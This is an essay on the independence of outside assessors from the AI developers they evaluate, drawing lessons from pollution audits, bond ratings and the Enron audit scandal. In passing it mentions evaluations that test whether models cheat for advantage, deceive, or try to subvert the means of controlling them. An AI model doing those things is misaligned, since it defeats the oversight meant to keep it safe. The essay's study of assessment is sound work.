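# The independence of outside assessors from the AI developers they assess

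## What independence means and why an assessment's credibility depends on it

An outside assessor of an AI company is independent when the company cannot distort what the assessor finds or publishes. This matters because the companies that build advanced AI models also make most of the public claims about how safe those models are, and hold most of the evidence. Customers, insurers, legislators and the public can do little to check those claims themselves, so they need an assessor whose findings they have reason to believe.

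### Developers, assessors, evaluations and audits

A developer is the company that builds the AI model under assessment, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An assessor is any person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Assessors include consulting firms that do this work, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests the most capable models.

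An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or put it in a situation where cheating would give it an advantage and see whether it cheats. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that such audits should cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. If a tester found that a model was good at breaking into networks, an auditor would check whether the developer then restricted the model as its own safety policy requires.

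Developers also check themselves, and a large company may use an internal audit team that is separate from the people who build the product. Such a team can often see more than any outsider. But the developer pays its members, and they normally cannot publish without the developer's permission, so they are not assessors, however honest they may be. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early when a release date is close.

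Most writers on AI use "third-party" for any outside body, but Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses the term more narrowly. It divides evaluations into first-party (done in-house), second-party (done by outsiders under contract to the developer) and third-party (done by people with no contract with the developer). The difference matters because an assessor that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's agreement, which normally comes with terms.

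### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have worked on this problem for far longer than anyone in AI, and their terms also work well for AI assessment. The profession's international code of ethics, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), distinguishes independence in fact, which IESBA (2025) calls independence of mind, from independence in appearance. Accountants are independent in fact when no outside influence compromises their judgement. They are independent in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider, looking at the circumstances, would be unlikely to conclude that their judgement was compromised. The outsider need not be an accountant, but must know enough to weigh the accountant's conclusions fairly.

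The code requires both because nobody can inspect a state of mind. An auditor who owns shares in a client may judge the client's books honestly, but a reader of the audit cannot tell. An assessor can also lack independence without any visible tie to a developer, for example by hoping for a job there.

Whether AI assessors appear independent has been loudly disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some assessors for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the membership of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, and found the same funders and people appearing repeatedly. One METR board member had been a founding advisor to Transluce, another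 assessor. The head of a third organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't show that any finding changed, and they could bias findings in different directions. A former OpenAI employee might go easy on OpenAI, while a funder who worries about AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results. But an informed outsider would want to know about these ties, which is all that the appearance test requires.

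Some definitions of independence require more than freedom from the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that assessors can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access and other infrastructure. Assessors must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. The paper illustrates the difference between taking part in an assessment and being able to carry it out independently with a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in 2025. Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows Singapore and the United Kingdom leading the exercise, and no Kenyan staff running the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects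 that Adan and colleagues studied, assessors who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

There is a trade-off between independence and access. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflicts of interest but see too little to judge the risk. One response is the embedded assessment, in which outside staff work in the developer's offices with close to an employee's access. This lets assessors see more, but working beside the people they are assessing may make them less independent.

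### Five threats to an assessor's judgement

IESBA sorts the things that can compromise an accountant into five categories. All of them have counterparts in AI.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could sway the assessor. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the nonprofit received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves paid nothing. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest. Still, more than a third of its income depended on the goodwill of people who worked for companies it might assess. Such funding could also bias an assessor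 against a developer. In November 2026 Transluce agreed to assess OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, and the larger group of donors worked for OpenAI's main rival. Transluce's policy calls for disclosure in that case as well.

A self-review threat arises when assessors have to judge something based on their own earlier work. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute as a "constructive partner" to developers, who could use its feedback on specific attacks to strengthen their safeguards. This feedback is useful for safety, but it means that when the institute tests the next version of the model, it is partly testing its own advice. A tester who helped to design a fix may be slow to look for a new way round it.

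Advocacy threatens an assessor's independence when the assessor promotes a client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally, and it named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic had partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. A firm that launches a line of business with a developer has a reason to speak well of that developer in public, and a harsh finding would conflict with the firm's own marketing. This incentive threatens Accenture's independence whether or not Accenture ever acts on it.

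Familiarity is the danger that a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the means of controlling them. Apollo, a research organisation that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, had already carried out several joint studies with OpenAI. Staff who share an office with a team for that long will get to know its members, hear their reasons and perhaps like them. The purpose of the placement is that they will also understand OpenAI's systems far better than a stranger would.

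The last category is intimidation, where actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Terms of service alone can deter researchers. Stanford CRFM observes that they may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a researcher looking for flaws may need to do both. An assessor who knows that the developer controls next year's access may hold back even if no one makes a threat.

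The categories overlap, and IESBA says that one circumstance can create several threats. A threat does not by itself disqualify an accountant, who has to judge whether it is at an acceptable level, again from the point of view of the informed outsider. If it is not, under the code the accountant can remove the circumstance, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat enough, or decline the work. Removing the circumstance is hard for AI assessors because the most common source of trouble is the developer's control over its own model.

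### What a developer can control

Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Considering these forms of control separately is useful because an arrangement can remove one and leave the others in place.

- Choice of assessor. Most outside assessments happen because a developer opted in or commissioned them. A developer that dislikes one assessor's findings can invite somebody else next time.
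- Payment. Money may arrive as a fee, a donation or free computing time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, rules out any reward that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the two sides. It does not rule out fees.
- Access. The developer decides which models, documents, logs and staff the assessor gets to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. When the pilot programme appeared, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as apparently much more restrictive.
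- Scope. An assessor can give an honest answer to a question that the developer chose for being harmless. The subject of the work set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. That is hardly a harmless topic, but a clean result there would reveal nothing about OpenAI's computer security.
- Time. Transluce has six weeks. Assessors who test a model just before release often have much less, and Kalkar and colleagues describe turnaround times so short that they get in the way of confident conclusions.
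- Review of the text. Developers have real secrets to protect, and nearly everyone accepts some right of redaction. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would define it narrowly, leave editorial control with the assessor and have the assessor indicate whether the missing text was material to the conclusions. Apollo obtained OpenAI's agreement that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
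- Ownership. A developer, or an investor in one, may own or govern the assessor. The Forum's letter excludes ownership or governance by leading AI companies.
- Jobs and shares. An assessor's employees may hold the developer's stock, may have worked there, or may want to.

The last item is the hardest to police. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and argues that its check on employment misses people who recently left a developer, used to consult for one or have a job offer pending. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a company offers an assessor four times his salary while he is evaluating it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out terms for four assessors in November 2026, does have a heading for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are minimum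 gaps between working for a company and assessing it, in either order.

Bak-Coleman's more troubling objection is that no conflict-of-interest policy can deal with the assessor's interest in future access. An assessor that refuses all money, owns no shares and employs nobody from the industry will still want the developer to give it access to the next model. Older auditing fields have much better evidence than AI does on how much any of these influences biases findings in practice.

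### What a bent assessment does to the reader's confidence

Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard works, and a reader thinks the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The claim then goes to an assessor that approves 95% of true claims and, by mistake, 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, the assessor would approve 760 of the 800 true ones and 40 of the 200 false ones. Since 760 of its 800 approvals would be right, an approval raises the reader's confidence from 80% to 95%.

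Now put in a lenient assessor, who approves the same share of true claims but 70% of false ones. That makes 140 mistaken approvals instead of 40. The reader's confidence after an approval is 760 out of 900, or about 84%, hardly better than before the assessment began. In general, writing *f* for the share of false claims that the assessor approves,

P(true | approved) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *f*)

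The value of the approval depends heavily on *f*, which a developer changes when it narrows the assessment's scope, cuts the time allowed or picks a sympathetic assessor. An assessor can be lenient without lying, for example because it had only three days to do the work.

The same formula explains why appearance matters even when the assessor is strict. A reader who cannot tell which kind of assessor this is, and thinks the two equally likely, has to use the average *f* of 45%, which gives a confidence of about 89% after an approval. The approval is then worth a good deal less to that reader, even though the strict assessor did its work properly.

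Auditor shopping, the search for an assessor who will give a favourable verdict, does similar damage even when every assessor is strict. Suppose a developer goes to three of the strict assessors, whose errors are independent of one another, and publishes only a favourable report. Each assessor rejects a false claim 80% of the time, so all three reject it 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. In the other 49% of cases, the developer has a favourable report to publish. Nearly every true claim also gets at least one approval. About 800 true claims and 98 false ones therefore end up with a favourable report, so a reader should be about 89% confident in a claim that has one. With ten assessors, the figure would be 82%. A reader who does not know about the other attempts will still be 95% confident. If the full record were one approval and two rejections, a reader who saw all of it should give the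 claim about a 7% chance of being true.

The result depends heavily on whether the assessors' errors are independent. If all three run the same tests and make the same mistakes, the developer gains nothing from the second and third assessments, and the figure stays at 95%. So a more varied field of assessors, though desirable for other reasons, gives a developer more to gain from shopping around unless it has to disclose every attempt.

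If a developer can block publication, a published approval from a single strict assessor still justifies 95% confidence in a claim, but the absence of a report becomes a worse sign. When the assessor always publishes, a claim without a report is one that nobody has assessed, so the reader's confidence stays at 80%. A published rejection lowers it to 20%. When the developer can block reports, readers can't tell rejected claims from unassessed ones. Suppose developers submit half of their 1,000 claims for assessment, regardless of whether they are true. Of the 500 unassessed claims, 400 are true. The assessor rejects another 100, of which 20 are true, and the developers block those reports. Readers now see 600 claims without reports, of which 420 are true, so they should have 70% confidence in each. Developers whose claims were rejected benefit, because readers have 70% confidence in those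 claims instead of 20%. For developers who never asked for an assessment, confidence falls from 80% to 70%.

A reader who knows that an assessment took place but sees no report can infer the rejection and arrive directly at 20%. So even a bare public statement that a review occurred, the least informative form of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues list, gives readers some information.

Real assessments seldom end in a plain yes or no, and the UK institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any system as safe. Readers also have no error rates to consult, so they have to guess at *f* from what they know of the circumstances. That is a reason to adopt the proposal in *Audit Cards* (2025) that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, what they covered, which methods and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the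 result.

### Who evaluates frontier models at present

The best available count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The study traces every evaluation cited in those cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

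Of the 519 evaluations found in the system cards, developers did 68% internally. That leaves roughly 166 done by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same outside organisations recur in different developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate them. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports the outside assessors. This funding was significantly more concentrated than a random allocation would produce.

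Reliance on a single funder can compromise assessors' independence even when the funder has no stake in any AI company. If five assessors all depend on the same foundation, they may share its view of which risks deserve attention, and their agreement then counts for less than it seems to.

The study has limits, some of which its authors point out. It relies on what assessors and funders disclose, so it misses undisclosed payments. It counts only the outside work that developers chose to cite in their system cards, so a critical report that a developer ignored would not appear. It also gives a ten-minute benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing. Its most important limit is that it records who pays for evaluations but does not test whether the money altered any result.

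Plenty of outside work exists beyond the system cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers subjects such as bias, privacy, and effects on labour and the environment, drew on 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources. The developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas. Outsiders can study much of this using released products and public data, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

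## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays: factories, bonds and company accounts

To learn whether payment changes what assessors report, researchers have to compare the reports with the truth under different hiring and payment arrangements. Economists have done this with pollution audits in India and, less directly, with bond ratings in the United States. The evidence on company accounts goes back further but is messier. All three fields normally use the auditee-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses its assessor and pays it.

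### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in western India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. Since 1996 the Gujarat High Court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to file an audit every year. Each plant chose its own audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. They sent their report to both the plant and the regulator, so the plant had little chance to hide the report.

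The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the trial that the reports were unreliable. Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported, because the fees were too low. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost about 40,000.

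The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed in the ordinary system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
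- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck from the start.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

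Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant in both groups.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it. They reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were over the limit. There were also more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because an auditor who hadn't measured anything would write a number just under the limit for clean and dirty plants alike.

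| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

We can use these results to estimate *f*, the share of false claims that an assessor approves. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the repeat readings in the ordinary system were over the limit. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they must have passed about 65% of the dirty ones. A regulator who saw a reading marked "compliant" could then be 66% confident that it was, compared with 56% before seeing any audit. In the reformed system, auditors passed about 14% of the dirty readings, and the regulator could be about 92% confident that a reading marked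 "compliant" was.

Plants may have caused some of the gap between audits and backchecks, since they knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters properly on those days. But plants in both groups knew the dates, so this can't explain why the gap was so much smaller in the reformed group.

Differences between the auditors can't explain the gap either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. The false reports came more from the terms the auditors worked under than from a few dishonest firms.

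About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's habits explain this pattern, because accurate audits changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

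The average fall depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers kept the extreme readings in because they had evidence that these were genuine.

#### What the trial could not separate

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes, so the trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and pay for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or return part of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checking. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of sampling would still have reason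 to invent results.

The evidence on two parts of the reform is weaker because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group, after falling through the first year. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently backchecked also reported more accurately at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

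So the trial is strong evidence against the ordinary auditee-pays model, but it doesn't show that ending payment by the company would be enough. Gujarat's 2015 reform kept that payment. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, neither auditors nor officials have any say, and plants pay a fixed price. Plants can therefore no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee.

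The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

### Bond ratings: who pays and who knows more

A company that borrows by selling bonds has to convince investors that it will repay them. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely repayment is, with AAA as the top grade. Before the crash of 1929, the agencies made their money by selling subscriptions to investors, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate inquiry. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

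In the four years between the two switches, the agencies often rated the same bond while different people paid them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this overlap to study corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. It compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of each bond, before and after S&P's switch. If the economy had made all bonds safer, both agencies' ratings should have risen and the gap between them should have stayed the same.

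When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on the bonds by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

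This study has no equivalent of the backcheck. It shows that S&P's ratings became more generous when issuers started to pay, but they didn't necessarily become less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches from charging investors to charging issuers. After an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings became more accurate and more timely predictors of default than those of an agency that still charged investors. Its more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper proposes that a contract with an agency encourages an issuer to share private information, which can justify a higher grade.

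AI assessors face the same trade-off between independence and access, and here access seems to have helped. Ratings are supposed to predict default, so predicting it better matters a lot. Better information or more lenient treatment could explain why ratings rose most for weaker borrowers, since private information probably matters more for a shaky company than for a solid one. It's harder to see why private information should matter more for bonds that bring in higher fees. Issuers' payments may well have bought both better information for the agency and somewhat more lenient treatment for the issuers.

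Rating agencies seem to become more lenient towards long-standing clients without becoming better informed about them. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. Investors appear to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

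Changing who pays can simply change who benefits from the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones expensive to hold, so an inflated rating suits them. An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated important companies in those shareholders' portfolios more favourably than S&P did, and that the difference grew with the size and length of the holding.

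### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

In the 2000s the agencies earned large sums by rating mortgage-backed securities, which entitle investors to the payments from thousands of home loans. They also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which often repackaged such securities. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

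The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) that credit rating agencies later cut to junk over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. An agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and $750,000 for rating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and it might lose those fees if it angered an issuer. Staff admitted in internal emails that ratings would not "hold". The agencies delayed tougher criteria to protect their market share and, once they had better models, often didn't apply them to securities they had already rated.

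The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already spent ten months examining Fitch, Moody's and S&P. The SEC (2008) found that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products, and that they did not always document why they departed from their own models or manage conflicts of interest well. The finance magazine CFO quoted an email from the examination in which an agency manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The SEC's chairman cautioned that connecting any one message to a specific problem would take more evidence.

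This evidence doesn't prove that payment by issuers caused the failure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists pressure from the financial firms that paid for ratings alongside flawed computer models, the drive for market share, too few staff despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. Moody's built its home-loan model on the assumption that house prices would rise on average, and gave little weight to a steep national fall. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

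Government rules also created a demand for high ratings, whether or not they were accurate. Banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against an AAA one, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, so they saved money by holding highly rated securities. Many other investors were allowed to buy only those. Congress gave the SEC some authority over the rating agencies in 2006 but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings. Courts treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so the agencies were not liable for misstatements.

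Several studies come closer to isolating the effect of money. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing CDO ratings judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued new ones, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the less accurate ratings. A study summarised by the Review of Finance compared errors across types of bond and found that ratings were most optimistic where agencies earned the most revenue.

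The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, still defends the model. It argues that ratings paid for by issuers give the market a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by government. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of the crisis years, those with higher ratings defaulted less over ten years than those with lower ones. That ranking is useful to an investor choosing between two securities, but it was little help to investors who had bought an AAA security believing it was about as safe as a government bond, which is what the grade was supposed to mean.

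In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies, aimed at ratings shopping, that required issuers to pay up front. Until then, an issuer could collect preliminary views from several agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. Payment in advance stops an issuer from making the fee depend on the grade, though an agency may still worry about losing the next job.

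### Arthur Andersen, Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a large American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Congress soon asked whether the consulting had compromised the audit, a question that the Congressional Research Service (2002) called important in its guide to the reform bills.

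In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning from a partnership, according to documents that Fox News (2015) reported. They decided to keep Enron as a client because they estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that they could manage the risks. In August Sherron Watkins, a whistleblower inside Enron, raised serious concerns with Andersen about the partnerships, but the firm stayed on.

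Enron's board commissioned an investigation, known as the Powers report, which found that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. Andersen had earned $5.7 million for its work on the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The firm's managing partner dismissed the findings as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shield Enron's leadership. The complaint was fair, though Andersen had an obvious interest in making it, because the board had investigated its own company and put much of the blame on an outsider.

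Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and billions of dollars in savings in the collapse, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. The collapse also put Andersen, which had employed 28,000 people, out of business. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes, the firm's reputation had already been damaged.

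Andersen's collapse is hard to reconcile with the theory that reputation keeps auditors honest. The firm had thousands of other clients and risked losing them all over its work for Enron. Enron's fees mattered far more to the partners who handled the account than to the firm as a whole, and those partners had a large part in the judgements that ruined the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed several things at once:

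- The Act put auditors of listed companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It decides who may audit these companies, inspects audit firms' work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines.
- Auditors may no longer sell certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit.
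- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. The firm itself can stay.
- A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This is a cooling-off period.
- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay.

Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Congress also let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, though the power to do so moved from managers to directors.

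### Whether the accounting remedies worked

The evidence on consulting fees is mixed. In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to narrowly beat profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments of a kind managers can use to smooth profits. Auditors are also supposed to warn investors when a company may not survive the next year, a warning the company would much rather avoid. In a 2002 study of companies in financial distress, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between fees for other services and auditors' willingness to issue that warning. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

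The results on mandatory rotation are discouraging. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms, and Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that new auditors worked more hours in their first year, fees later rose, and the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first few years after a change than it was later on. A new firm makes more mistakes while it learns the client's business. A long relationship may well make an assessor both better informed and more sympathetic, which would reconcile this result with Mählmann's finding that long relationships made credit ratings more lenient. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the client is to understand.

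Gujarat also had a rotation rule, and its auditors still reported falsely. When the client picks the replacement, the new auditor has the same reason to please the client as the old one did.

The evidence for inspection is stronger. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors' clients had shares listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating profits. Countries that barred the inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. But inspection is the part of Sarbanes-Oxley most like a backcheck, and it seems to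 have worked even though clients still paid their auditors.

The accounting studies share the weakness of measuring audit quality indirectly. They use signs such as warnings that a company may not survive, or unusual accounting adjustments, because nobody re-audits a random fifth of the accounts two weeks later. The studies of consulting fees also compare only companies that choose and pay their own auditors. They can show whether extra consulting money makes audits worse, but not how much bias the basic arrangement causes, and the large distortions in Gujarat arose from the fee for the audit itself. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly, which is much of why their trial is so valuable.

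There is evidence that the auditee-pays model can bring better information, and that strong legal and reputational penalties may limit the bias. But Gujarat shows how inaccurate reporting can become when those penalties exist and are not enforced. I would rely on Gujarat more for the direction of the bias than for its size, because auditors there sold cheap audits with almost no supervision.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

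The incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits also arises when AI developers choose their assessors, as they usually do, because an assessor who hopes for repeat work gains from a reputation for leniency. A plant in Gujarat that paid less than the cost of sampling was unlikely to get real samples. Short deadlines can cause a similar problem in AI assessments, since a developer that allows three days for a month's work is unlikely to get thorough tests, whatever it pays.

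Random assignment would be much harder to copy in AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms shared the work, and one qualified firm could easily replace another because they all measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and the few qualified assessors specialise. Random assignment might send experts on deceptive behaviour to judge a developer's computer security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors could fill such gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia, and they count the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems. Duflo and colleagues thought assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, but longer assignments also give auditors more time to grow close to their clients.

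An assessor with few potential clients has more to lose by displeasing one. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI assessor that one leading developer shuts out loses access to a large part of its subject. Having few assessors could help, because Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to guard their reputations. They add that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Andersen, one of only five big accounting firms, is an example.

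AI may differ most from these fields in lacking a settled standard. A pollution reading can be checked against a limit of 150 milligrams, a bond eventually defaults or is repaid, and accounts have to follow detailed rules. AI has no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough, or on what result would make a model too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. An AI assessor can therefore be lenient without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test or describing a worrying result in milder words. A second team that repeated the same test would get the same numbers.

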